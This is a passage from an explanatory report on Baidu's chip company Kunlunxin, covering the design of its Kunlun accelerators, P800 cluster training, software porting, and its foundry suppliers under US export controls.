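# Kunlunxin, Baidu's AI chip company, and its Kunlun accelerators

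## Where Kunlunxin came from and how its first two chips work

Kunlunxin (昆仑芯, roughly "Kunlun chip", after the Kunlun mountains) is a Chinese company that designs AI accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks faster or more cheaply than a general-purpose processor. It began as a hardware team inside Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine. Baidu spun the team out in 2021 and still controls the company. Its main chips are the Kunlun 1, the Kunlun 2, the P800 and the M100. Buyers mostly get them as cards, which are circuit boards that hold an accelerator and its memory and plug into a server.

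The Kunlun 1 went into production in 2020 and the Kunlun 2 in 2021. Both are old by late 2026 standards, so their speeds are a poor guide to what Kunlunxin sells now. Their designs still show how the company's engineers think a chip should divide its work, under an architecture that Baidu calls the XPU.

### From rewirable chips to a company

Baidu started working on accelerators in 2010 or 2011; company accounts differ on the year. 张 (2021) reports in *7nm昆仑二代量产 百度芯片直面通用化商用化大考*, an article in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, that Baidu's founder Robin Li traced the chip effort to the demands of Baidu's own applications. These included speech recognition, image recognition and the language models behind search.

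A company in that position can design an application-specific chip, an ASIC, whose circuits do one kind of job well and never change. Baidu's engineers at first decided against it. Their slides for the 2014 Hot Chips conference, *SDA*, object that an ASIC has high one-off engineering costs and takes too long to design for an internet company that keeps changing its software. They chose FPGAs instead, chips whose circuitry an engineer can rewire after manufacture. An FPGA cost hundreds of dollars and drew less than 40 watts. The target was 400 billion floating-point operations per second, more than a 16-core server could manage, on a card that would fit existing data centres. The slides also list the drawbacks: FPGAs took long to program, floating-point arithmetic was a difficulty, and they had less memory bandwidth than ordinary processors or GPUs. (Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes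 per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. It turns out to matter a great deal below.)

According to Baidu Tech Salon's *How Kunlun XPU‑R Redefines AI Compute*, a summary of a company talk, the team had its first FPGA card in 2013 and a second generation in 2015, and by 2017 Baidu had deployed more than 12,000 of the chips. That year *XPU*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, introduced the architecture of that name, which still ran on an FPGA. The lead author, Jian Ouyang, was a Baidu engineer who later ran Kunlunxin. The Next Platform's *An Early Look at Baidu’s Custom AI and Analytics Processor* noted at the time that Baidu might turn the design into an ASIC if it proved useful.

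Baidu announced such a chip in July 2018, under the name Kunlun. In the announcement, which TechPowerUp carried, Baidu promised 260 TOPS at 100 watts and nearly 30 times the speed of its original FPGA accelerator. TOPS stands for trillions of integer operations per second, and TFLOPS is the same count for floating-point numbers. Both are theoretical peaks, which designers calculate by multiplying the number of arithmetic circuits by the clock speed, and real programs fall short of them. By December 2019, when Samsung and Baidu said they were about to start manufacturing, the power figure had risen to 150 watts (Shilov, 2019, *Samsung Kicks Off Mass Production of AI Chip for Baidu*).

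In June 2021 Baidu set up Kunlunxin as a separate company with Ouyang as chief executive. Outside investors had put in money that March, at a valuation of about 13 billion yuan. Baidu kept most of the shares, and still held over 70% in late 2022, according to Hu in *Baidu's Kunlun Xin mass produces 7nm XPU-R chips for autonomous driving*. 张 reports that more than 20,000 Kunlun 1 chips were in use by the time of the spin-out. An unnamed industry figure in the same article says that companies like Baidu design chips for their own workloads, and that it is hard to go from there to supplying the whole industry as Nvidia does.

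### Two kinds of arithmetic unit

Baidu's engineers had evidently thought about that problem. The fullest public description of the Kunlun 1 is *Baidu Kunlun* (Ouyang, Noh et al., 2020), a slide deck for that year's Hot Chips conference. Noh and three co-authors worked for Samsung's manufacturing arm. *Baidu Kunlun* begins by saying that the chip should aim at mainstream buyers and as much volume as possible, and so must run as many kinds of AI program as possible.

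Neural networks are hard to design a chip for because they mix two kinds of work. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which repeats the same multiply and add steps billions of times. A circuit that does only this can be small and energy-efficient. But networks also use other operations, up to a thousand different ones in the common software frameworks according to the slides, and some of these access memory in unpredictable patterns. Fixed circuits for all of them would fill the chip. Programmable cores can handle any of them, but they use far more area and energy per operation.

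The Kunlun 1 combines matrix circuits with small programmable cores. The matrix circuits sit in blocks that Baidu calls SDNNs, for "software-defined neural network engine". The cores are grouped in clusters of 16 and handle single numbers and short rows of numbers. Developers can program them in a version of C or C++. The chip consists of two identical compute units, each with four SDNNs, four clusters and 16 megabytes of on-chip memory that the SDNNs and clusters share. Each unit also has 8 gigabytes of external memory, which it can read at 256 gigabytes per second. The whole card, the K200, therefore has 16 gigabytes of external memory and a total bandwidth of 512 gigabytes per second.

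The external memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast and expensive. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor on a slice of silicon, where thousands of fine wires connect the stacks to the processor.

The published layout has eight clusters of 16 cores, for a total of 128. There is no obvious way to get from that to the "thousands of small cores" in the 2018 announcement, unless individual multipliers count as cores.

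The chip's peak speed depends on the number format. It is 256 TOPS with 8-bit integers (INT8), 64 TOPS with 16-bit integers or floating-point numbers (INT16 or FP16), and 16 TOPS with 32-bit numbers. Each doubling of the width divides the speed by four, which is consistent with multiplication circuitry growing roughly with the square of the number of digits. *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (Cutress, 2020) reports that the presenter, asked about 4-bit integers after the talk, said they ran at the INT8 rate. It also reports that the card's cooling has to handle 150 watts, but that the card drew 70 to 90 watts in real use.

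Baidu followed up with a two-page paper, *Kunlun* (Ouyang, Du and colleagues, 2021), for the circuit designers' conference ISSCC. The organisers' summary in ISSCC's *2021 Press Kit* (2020) gives the chip's peak as 281 TOPS, while other official figures are 256 and 260. A higher clock speed would explain the 281 figure, though that is a guess. The summary also describes the chip as suitable for both training (adjusting a model's parameters on data) and inference (running the finished model to get answers), and reports that Baidu was using it in web search.

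### One multiplication, from memory to result

As a test, Baidu multiplied two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in INT8. Each matrix has about 16.8 million one-byte entries, enough to fill a compute unit's on-chip memory, so the chip has to process them in pieces. Baidu's slides do not show how its software divides the matrices, but the following division would fit.

The server's main processor first sends both matrices over the standard PCIe connection into the card's HBM. Each compute unit then loads half the rows of the first matrix, about 8 megabytes, and keeps them on the chip. The second matrix comes in from HBM in strips of 512 columns, 2 megabytes at a time. The SDNNs multiply the stored rows by the strip's columns and add up the products while the next strip loads. Each finished block of results goes into the shared on-chip memory. If the next step isn't a multiplication, such as setting all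 negative numbers to zero, a cluster can read the block from there without a trip to HBM and back. The final results go out to HBM. The software decides in advance which hardware unit does what; the presenter confirmed to Cutress's audience that the scheduling was static.

The whole job takes 137 billion multiplications and additions, or 0.54 milliseconds at the peak rate. Meanwhile, each compute unit moves about 34 million bytes in and out, which takes 0.13 milliseconds at 256 gigabytes per second. So arithmetic is the bottleneck, which is what a chip designer wants. This happens because the chip uses each number thousands of times after fetching it.

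### Baidu's tests against Nvidia cards

Baidu ran all the comparisons in the 2020 slides itself. The rival was mostly Nvidia's T4, a common inference card of the time:

| Workload | Settings | Kunlun 1 format | Nvidia card and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 4,096 × 4,096 | INT8 | T4 and P4, INT8 |
| YOLOv3 (finds objects in images) | batches of 1 and 4 | INT16 | T4, FP16 |
| BERT-base (reads text) | 128 tokens, batches of 12 and 16 | INT16 | T4, FP16 |
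| Three models from Baidu search | two language, one vision | not stated | T4, not stated |
| Customised Mask R-CNN (outlines objects) | 920 × 1,120 pixels, industrial machine | not stated | T4, not stated |

Ouyang and colleagues say they used 16-bit numbers for YOLOv3 because INT8 made the model 5 to 8% less accurate on the T4. That is a fair reason, and the choice didn't favour the Kunlun 1, whose peak performance is three quarters lower at 16 bits than at INT8.

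Other parts of the comparison are harder to accept. Two of the five rows rest on Baidu's private or customised models, which no outsider can rerun. Cutress noted 256 TOPS for the matrix multiplication, which is the full theoretical peak, but the scale on Baidu's own chart ends at 250. While watching, he commented, "These benchmarks are very odd". Baidu had already made a bolder claim in 2019, in an announcement carried by The Fast Mode, that its language model Ernie ran three times faster on the Kunlun than on a "conventional GPU/FPGA-accelerating model". It is unclear which card that was. The Kunlun 1 was doing real work in Baidu's search engine, which is better evidence than the charts that the chip worked, but doesn't show that it beat a T4.

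### What changed in the Kunlun 2

Baidu announced mass production of the Kunlun 2 in August 2021. Li said it was far more capable than the first chip and also much more general, so he was still addressing the old worry that the design was too narrow. The process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, went from 14nm to 7nm, which means denser circuits.

The second chip uses simpler memory than the first, replacing HBM with GDDR6, the type that graphics cards use. Its packaging is simpler too. *Baidu Kunlun II A2S1CAXGA SoC Packaging Quick Look Analysis*, a teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights, describes a single piece of silicon from TSMC on an ordinary circuit board, whereas the first chip needed a more elaborate package from Samsung. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Kunlun Chip XPU Architecture, Software Stack, and Programming Model Overview*, memory bandwidth stayed at 512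 gigabytes per second, but that page summarises a Kunlunxin talk and is the weakest source for any number in this comparison.

It also gives the new layout, which has six SDNNs instead of eight and still has eight clusters, but with 64 cores in each, for a total of 512. This shifts the balance towards the programmable side. Shared on-chip memory doubled to 64 megabytes. Baidu Tech Salon's *Kunlun Core AI Chips*, from a 2022 talk by the company's head of chip development, adds that the chip can encode and decode video, which the Kunlun 1 could not, and that several chips can exchange data directly. Kunlunxin sold the chip on the R200 card, for inference in data centres, and combined eight chips in a larger product, the R480-X8.

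| | Kunlun 1 (K200 card) | Kunlun 2 (R200 card) |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | 14nm | 7nm |
| External memory | HBM | GDDR6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 512 GB/s | 512 GB/s |
| Shared on-chip memory | 32 MB | 64 MB |
| INT8 peak | 256 TOPS | 256 TOPS |
| FP16 peak | 64 TFLOPS | 128 TFLOPS |
| Power rating | 150 W | under 150 W |
| FP16 operations per byte | 125 | 250 |

Baidu said that the Kunlun 2 was two to three times as fast as its predecessor, and Tom's Hardware's *Baidu Unveils Kunlun II AI Chip* billed it as a rival to Nvidia's A100. The published FP16 peak doubled, which matches the lower end of Baidu's claim, but the INT8 peak stayed at 256 TOPS. No published specification gives a threefold gain in arithmetic speed.

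Real programs could still have gained more than the peak figures suggest. One layer of BERT-base has about 7 million parameters, which take up 14 megabytes at 16 bits. That almost fills the on-chip memory of a Kunlun 1 compute unit and leaves hardly any room for the text being processed, whereas the Kunlun 2 has space for the layer several times over. Baidu Tech Salon reports that real models sped up by more than the specifications did, but gives no numbers. Its *What Drives Kunlun Chip’s 10‑Year Rise in China’s AI Hardware Market?* claims 1.5 to 2 times the throughput of "leading 150W GPUs" without naming the GPUs. Two years after the launch, the *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update* (2023), which collects published performance data on accelerators, still described the two- to threefold figure as something that Baidu "touted". It seems sensible to assume a doubling for 16-bit work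 and to treat any larger gain as unproven.

### Operations per byte, and why language models are different

The last row of the table shows how many FP16 operations each chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. The Kunlun 1 can do 64 trillion operations per second and fetch 512 billion bytes per second, so its figure is 125. The Kunlun 2's is 250. If a program does fewer operations than this on each byte it fetches, the arithmetic units are idle some of the time because memory can't supply data fast enough.

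In Baidu's own test, BERT was far from that limit. With a batch of 12 texts of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, the chip uses every parameter 1,536 times per fetch. Each parameter takes up two bytes and each use requires a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does about 1,536 operations per byte.

When a large language model writes an answer, by contrast, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the parameters again for each token. With a single user, the chip does two operations for every two bytes it reads, a ratio of 1. At that ratio, the Kunlun 1 would use less than 1% of its peak FP16 speed and the Kunlun 2 about 0.4%. A small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. Reading them takes 27 milliseconds on either chip, so neither can produce more than about 37 tokens per second, even though the Kunlun 2 has twice the peak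 speed. Storing the parameters in 8 bits would help both chips equally, because it would halve the number of bytes to read.

Operators can get around this by serving many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every user. The Kunlun 1 would need about 125 simultaneous users to keep its FP16 units busy, and the Kunlun 2 about 250. But each conversation needs its own memory, and on a 16-gigabyte K200 the model above leaves only 2 gigabytes for all of them. The Kunlun 2's extra computing power does help when a model processes a long prompt, because the model can process those tokens together, much as BERT does.

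This is understandable, because the designers were building for search, speech and vision at a time when few companies had a chatbot to run. The next chip, the P800, raised peak FP16 performance to 345 TFLOPS, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026), but memory limits how much a language model benefits from that increase.

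## The P800, the M100 and the clusters built from them

The P800 is the third-generation Kunlun chip and the one used in Kunlunxin's large clusters. *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, dates the P800's launch to 2024. The chip's public specifications come from several sources and vary in reliability.

The most reliable specifications for the P800 come from Baidu's quick-start instructions for training its language model ERNIE 4.5 on the chip, which include a status printout from a server with eight of the cards. Each card has 96 gigabytes of external memory and a power limit of 400 watts, and draws about 90 watts when idle. The printout also lists 96 megabytes of "L3", presumably the shared on-chip memory, which was 64 megabytes on the Kunlun 2. Only TechInsights and the Chinese press give the FP16 peak of 345 TFLOPS. 快科技 also reports that the external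 memory is HBM, so Kunlunxin went back to the faster type after using GDDR6 in the Kunlun 2.

TechInsights considers the P800 comparable to Nvidia's A100 and to the Ascend 910B from Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier of AI accelerators. The table also includes the H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for China, because Kunlunxin's next product is compared with it.

| | Kunlunxin P800 | Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | Huawei Ascend 910B | Nvidia H20 |
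|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 peak | 345 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS | 320 TFLOPS | 148 TFLOPS |
| External memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 64 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | unknown | 2.04 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Power limit | 400 W | 400 W | 400 W | 400 W |
| FP16 operations per byte | unknown | 153 | 200 | 37 |

The Ascend figures are from *昇腾 910B* in EvoKernel's specifications database, which marks them as the vendor's claims. The P800's stated peak speed is 11% higher than the A100's and 8% higher than the 910B's. Those margins are small compared with how far real programs fall short of peak speed. Both rivals are also older than the P800, the A100 by four years. Huawei has moved on to its Ascend 950 generation, and 快科技 reports that Kunlunxin is working on a new P-series chip to compete with it.

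Baidu's instructions, TechInsights' summary and 快科技 don't give the P800's memory bandwidth, which limits how fast it can generate text for a single user, as with the earlier chips. If its bandwidth matched the 910B's, the P800 could generate at most about 114 tokens per second from a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. If it matched the H20's, the limit would be about 286. The limit for the Kunlun 1 and 2 is 37, so the P800 is probably a big improvement, but outsiders can't tell how big.

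### From eight cards to thousands

A standard P800 server holds eight cards, with a total of 768 gigabytes of external memory. The cards in a server exchange data over fast direct links, while servers exchange data over a slower network. A cluster is a large number of these servers on one network. A supernode extends the fast links beyond a single server, so software can treat dozens or hundreds of cards almost as one machine. Baidu introduced P800 supernodes with 32 and 64 cards in April 2025, according to 网易, and followed them with the Tianchi 256, which joins 256 cards.

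Large models need many cards partly because they don't fit on one. In a common training setup, each parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, which requires at least 12 P800s, before it processes any text.

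Baidu sets a minimum of 112 cards for fully retraining ERNIE 4.5, a model with 300 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 4.8 of the 10.8 terabytes on those cards, leaving the rest for intermediate results. LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, needs only 16 cards.

The most detailed public account of training on P800s is by Dong, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Qianfan-VL*, a paper from Baidu's cloud division about models that process images and text. The team split the work in three ways at once:

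- Tensor parallelism divides the matrices of each layer among the cards in a server. Each card computes part of the result, and the cards combine the parts before the next layer starts.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of servers, which pass the data along like an assembly line. Some cards sit idle while the line fills and empties. The team kept this below 5% of the time.
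- Data parallelism runs several copies of the whole arrangement on different examples. After each step, the copies average their gradients so that they stay identical.

All three require the cards to exchange data, and tensor parallelism is the most demanding. Baidu's instructions don't state the P800's link speeds, but the Ascend 910B's can serve as a stand-in. EvoKernel lists the 910B's speeds as 392 gigabytes per second inside the server and 25 gigabytes (200 gigabits) per second per card between servers.

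If eight P800s process 8,192 tokens with the largest Qianfan-VL model, which has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, the arithmetic takes 0.42 seconds at peak speed. The cards must also combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times in all, and each card sends about 235 megabytes each time. This communication takes a total of 0.1 seconds on the fast links, but it would take 1.5 seconds on the slow ones, and the cards would spend most of their time waiting. This is why Dong and colleagues kept tensor parallelism within servers, and why a supernode, which extends the fast links to more cards, is worth its price.

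According to Dong and colleagues, the P800 has separate circuits for communication and matrix multiplication, whereas on ordinary GPUs the two tasks compete for the same resources. This should also help, because a P800 can start multiplying the first blocks of data while later blocks are still arriving. The team reports that this overlap cut the total time of large operations by 40%.

Faster links have limited benefits, though. 网易 reports that the Tianchi 256 has four times the link bandwidth of its predecessor, but 快科技 reports only 25% more throughput. If nothing else changed, communication took up about 27% of the time before the upgrade, and quadrupling the bandwidth cut that part by three quarters.

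Adding cards has diminishing returns for the same reason. Scaling efficiency is the actual speed-up from adding cards divided by the speed-up under perfect scaling. Dong and colleagues report over 90% on more than 5,000 P800s. At a developer conference in May 2026, Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, gave a figure of over 85% for clusters of 10,000 cards, according to Coinlive. At that efficiency, 10,000 cards do the work of about 8,500 with perfect scaling. Neither source gives the size of the baseline cluster, and a larger baseline raises the percentage.

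### Failures and the effective training rate

At the same conference, Shen Dou reported an effective training rate of 97% on a Kunlun cluster. Coinlive's report doesn't define the term, which usually means the share of elapsed time a training job spends making progress that isn't later lost. When a job runs on thousands of cards, they work in lockstep, so one broken card or network cable can stop all of them. Engineers then have to find the fault, swap in a spare server and reload the last saved copy of the model. Everything the cluster computed since that copy was saved is lost.

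If the cluster does useful training 97% of the time, it loses 21.6 of the 720 hours in a 30-day run. Across 10,000 cards, that is 216,000 card-hours.

If each stoppage wastes an hour, a 97% rate allows about 21 of them in the month, or one every 33 hours. With 10,000 cards, the average card can cause a stoppage only once in 38 years. A cluster of 32,000 equally reliable cards would stop about every 10 hours, and its rate would fall to about 90% unless the engineers cut the time lost per stoppage to 19 minutes. A rate of 97% is therefore respectable at this scale if it held for a long run, but Coinlive's summary of Shen's remarks doesn't include the length of the run.

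The rate doesn't measure how fast the cards work while they are running, so a job could run 97% of the time and still use only a third of the chips' peak speed. Multiplying the rate by the 85% scaling efficiency gives 82%, so a 10,000-card cluster would do the work of 8,200 cards that scaled perfectly and never stopped.

### What Baidu has trained on P800s

Baidu switched on its best-known P800 cluster in April 2025. Some reports put it at 30,000 cards and others, including 快科技's, at 32,000. The larger number is probably right, since 30,000 could be a rounded version of it. At eight cards per server, 32,000 cards would fill 4,000 servers. A single job may never have used the whole cluster. Baidu has also delivered several clusters of around 10,000 P800s since 2025, according to *百度高管回应昆仑芯上市进展* (刘, 2026).

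The best-documented job is the training of Qianfan-VL, which used more than 5,000 P800s for a single task. Dong and colleagues built its three models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, from existing ones. The two larger models started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and all three took their image-processing part from InternViT. Only the small adapter connecting the language and image parts started from scratch. The team then trained the models further on about 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

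This was still a serious test of the hardware. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the 70-billion-parameter model needed around 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of peak speed, 5,000 P800s would take three weeks. Further training also requires the chips to compute and exchange gradients, just as training from scratch does. But the job doesn't show whether a P800 cluster can train a much larger model from scratch over several months.

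The resulting models are good at reading documents and weaker on general knowledge. The largest scored 94.75% on DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, compared with 95.75% for Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen2.5-VL. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, it scored 58% and Qwen scored 66%. Dong and colleagues attribute the weakness to gaps in the training data, which is plausible because a chip fault would be unlikely to damage general knowledge and leave document reading intact.

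Baidu's claim about ERNIE 5.1, one of its main language models, is bigger but has less evidence behind it. Shen said in May 2026 that a fully domestic Kunlun cluster had finished training an "important version" of the model. The Decoder points out that Baidu has not released the model's weights. The training was also not a full run from scratch, because Baidu built ERNIE 5.1 as a smaller sub-model of ERNIE 5.0.

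The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains how that is possible. While training the large model, Baidu's software repeatedly picked out smaller versions of it, with fewer layers or fewer parameters per layer, and trained those too. The smaller versions inherit what the large model has learned. One of them kept nearly all of the large model's performance with 36% of its total parameters.

Baidu trained ERNIE 5.0, which has over a trillion parameters, from scratch, so the model would be much stronger evidence if Baidu had used P800s. The overview in the ERNIE 5.0 report mentions only "GPU nodes", which could include Kunlun chips because the Chinese press often calls them GPUs. Public evidence supports large-scale further training on P800s but doesn't settle whether Baidu has trained a frontier-size model on them from scratch.

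### Moving software from CUDA to the XPU

Most AI software is written for Nvidia chips and CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming them. The more directly a model's code uses CUDA, the harder it is to move the model to Kunlun chips. Developers write most models in a framework such as PyTorch or Baidu's PaddlePaddle, with commands like "multiply these matrices". The framework calls a small program, or kernel, that performs the operation on a particular chip. If Kunlunxin has written a kernel for every operation in the model, the model's own code needs almost no changes.

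Baidu's instructions for ERNIE 4.5 show this easy case. The user checks the driver, starts a prepared software container and installs the XPU version of PaddlePaddle. A second package adds operations that Kunlunxin's engineers wrote to speed up training. Training then starts with a single command and a settings file for the XPU. According to the instructions, the setup takes 5 to 15 minutes. They require a development build of PaddlePaddle from October 2025, so the software was still changing quickly.

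Models with hand-written CUDA kernels are harder to run on the XPU, because someone has to rewrite the kernels and check that the results match. 网易 describes Kunlunxin's software as compatible with "mainstream deep learning frameworks, including CUDA", but CUDA is a platform rather than a framework, and it's unclear from this description whether existing kernels run without changes. Dong and colleagues ran models from the Llama, Qwen and InternViT families on P800s, which shows that the approach works for common designs from outside Baidu.

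Kernels that work can still be slow. In November 2026 Baidu reported that its engineers had used an automated research system, ERNIE Evolve, to speed up a model called ERNIE 5.5 Flash on the P800. The account appears in 财新网's *财报公告* (2026), a sponsored article with data from Baidu. The engineers set the goal, marked which code the system could change and kept their usual tests. The system then proposed changes, edited the code and ran experiments. In a test that prioritised quick responses, the best version generated text about 6.2 times as fast as the baseline and passed every correctness check. One failed attempt, which replaced specialised communication code with a general-purpose version, made the model 14% slower.

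The article doesn't give the speed in tokens per second or explain how well Baidu had tuned the baseline. A sixfold gain from software alone suggests that the baseline was far below what the chip could do. P800 owners may be able to get much more out of cards they already have, but the gain is little help in comparing the P800 with an Nvidia chip.

Baidu makes a similar comparison for another new model, ERNIE Lightning, which runs on a single eight-card server. Baidu claims a 50% better return on investment than on comparable chips. 东方财富网's *百度加快布局推理芯片 昆仑芯M300与天池1024卡超节点计划明年上市* (2026) notes that Baidu hasn't said which chips it means or how it calculated the return.

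### The M100, the M300 and larger supernodes

Baidu announced the next two chips in November 2025. The M100 is for inference, and the M300 is for both inference and the training of very large models. Kunlunxin first showed an M100 in public in July 2026. 快科技 reports that it relies on an all-Chinese supply chain and has slightly less memory than the H20, its main competitor. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but reads memory quickly, so it needs only 37 operations per byte to stay busy. This ratio suits text generation much better than the Kunlun 2's 250. Baidu hasn't published the M100's speed or bandwidth, so it is unclear how close its ratio is to the H20's.

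It is also unclear whether the M100 is on the market. On 12 November 2026 Baidu said that the chip had launched on schedule, according to 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026). Four days later, Baidu's quarterly results said it expected the M100 to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). Both statements could be true if customers were receiving small early batches. But the M100 was originally due in early 2026, so "on schedule" is generous, and the quarterly results are the safer guide to when buyers can get the chip in quantity.

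| Product | Date first announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M100 | early 2026 | ready for mass production by year-end, Baidu expects |
| M300 | early 2027 | planned for 2027, no specifications published |
| Tianchi 256 | 2026 | first switched on in April, launch planned for June |
| Tianchi 512 | 2026 | no launch announced at Baidu's November event |
| Thousand-card Tianchi | 2028 | moved up to 2027, with 1,024 cards |

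The 1,024-card Tianchi is the only product Baidu has brought forward. It will have eight cabinets of 128 cards each. An unnamed source told Southern Metropolis Daily, in a report carried by 东方财富网, that the cards will use the M300. If so, the supernode can't arrive before that chip does. The cards will communicate over optical fibre instead of copper, whose electrical signals weaken quickly with distance, making it hard to link cards in different cabinets. Baidu claims 2.5 times the training performance and three times the inference performance of the previous generation. It also says a new network design can connect up to 500,000 cards in one cluster, though it hasn't announced plans to build one that large.

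Almost every major computing vendor at the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai showed a supernode, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), and Huawei's latest also has 1,024 cards.

Baidu says that the 1,024-card system can train a model with 5 trillion parameters. It made a similar claim for the Tianchi 512, which Briefly's *Baidu launches new generation of Ernie AI* describes as 512 P800s that can train a model with 1 trillion parameters. Such claims are mostly about whether the model fits in memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1 trillion parameters need 16 terabytes, and 512 P800s have 49 terabytes. Five trillion would need 80 terabytes, so each of the 1,024 cards would need at least 78 gigabytes, and in practice a good deal more.

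A single Tianchi 512 can hold the trillion-parameter model in memory, but would need about 19 months to train it from scratch. This estimate assumes that the model uses 3% of its parameters for each token, roughly as ERNIE 5.0 does, that it trains on 20 trillion tokens, and that the chips run at 40% of peak speed. Training it in a useful time would require connecting many supernodes, which would bring back the problems of a large cluster, including slower links between supernodes and more failures.

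## Who manufactures the chips and what US rules restrict

Kunlunxin designs its chips in Beijing and pays other companies to make them. Most of those companies are foreign or rely on foreign machines, so the US government can intervene at several points in production.

### From a design to a finished card

Three suppliers dominate the market for chip design software: the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, the US-based unit of a German group. In May 2025 the US government ordered them to stop selling to China without a licence, and it lifted the order in July.

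The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' chips. The main ones for AI accelerators are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and SMIC in mainland China. All three need machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese manufacturers. Chinese foundries have never been able to buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC makes 7nm-class chips with older machines, so it has to print some layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

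South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They are also the main suppliers of GDDR6 memory, which is easier to get because no US rule specifically restricts it.

The last step is packaging. An accelerator with HBM needs an interposer, the slice of silicon that wires the memory stacks to the processor, and few companies can make and assemble interposers reliably. A chip with graphics memory doesn't need one.

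### Who made each generation

Samsung made the Kunlun 1, according to Samsung and Baidu. Shilov reported that Samsung would also use its own I-Cube packaging for the chip. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun1-T AI Processor with Samsung I-Cube 2.5D Package Technology* confirms the packaging and describes two HBM stacks beside the processor.

For the Kunlun 2, Baidu switched to TSMC. The evidence is the teardown by TechInsights, which is more reliable than a press report.

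The P800 is harder to trace. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) describes two versions of its package, one using Samsung's I-CubeS4 design and the other using an interposer made in China. Both fit the same circuit board, so Kunlunxin could keep building cards if Samsung stopped packaging for it. A second packaging supplier would not help, however, if the foundry stopped making the processor.

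The public summaries of TechInsights' P800 work don't name that foundry, but Samsung is the most likely candidate. In November 2026 the Financial Times named Baidu's Kunlun business as a Samsung chip customer, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), an article from the Korean news site iNews24. MobileMasr's *Samsung Foundry Surpasses 80% Yield on 4nm Chips* lists Baidu among the customers for Samsung's 4nm process, but it is a weak source and doesn't specify which Baidu chip.

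Kunlunxin reportedly moved to a Chinese foundry with the M100, but 快科技's report of an all-Chinese supply chain doesn't name the manufacturer. If the M100 is a 7nm-class chip, SMIC is the obvious candidate, because *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes it as China's only foundry at that level.

| Chip | Process node | Foundry | Packaging | Evidence for the foundry |
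|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun 1 | 14nm | Samsung | Samsung, with interposer | announcement by Samsung and Baidu |
| Kunlun 2 | 7nm | TSMC | no interposer | teardown |
| P800 | unconfirmed | probably Samsung | Samsung and Chinese versions | Samsung packaging and one press report |
| M100 | unconfirmed | probably SMIC | reportedly Chinese | press report of an all-Chinese supply chain |

### How US law reaches a chip designed in Beijing

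Under its foreign direct product rules, the US claims that it can apply its export law to a chip made in Taiwan or South Korea if American technology or equipment was used to make it. The rules cover practically every advanced foundry. TSMC and Samsung comply because they can't run their factories without American machines.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of powerful AI chips and of the tools for making advanced ones. At first the chip limits covered only processors that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. A year later the bureau dropped the condition about links, because Nvidia had slowed the links on its chips for China and kept selling them. The tool limits restrict how advanced SMIC's chips can be, including any Kunlun chips it makes.

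The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (December 2024) extended US export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. This made it harder for a Chinese company to have a processor made in China and buy Korean memory for it.

The rules still had a weakness, because a foundry sees a chip's layout but relies largely on its customer to say what the chip is and who will use it. In 2024 TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the foundry due diligence rule.

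It reversed the burden of proof. The rule applies to logic chips, meaning processors rather than memory, made at the 16/14nm node or below. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains, the bureau presumes that such a chip is a restricted data-centre chip when a foundry or packaging company wants to export it. The foundry could overcome the presumption in two main ways:

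- The chip's designer had approved or authorised status from the US government.
- The foundry, or a packaging company with US approval, confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packaging had to take place outside China.

### The test applied to the P800 and the Kunlun 2

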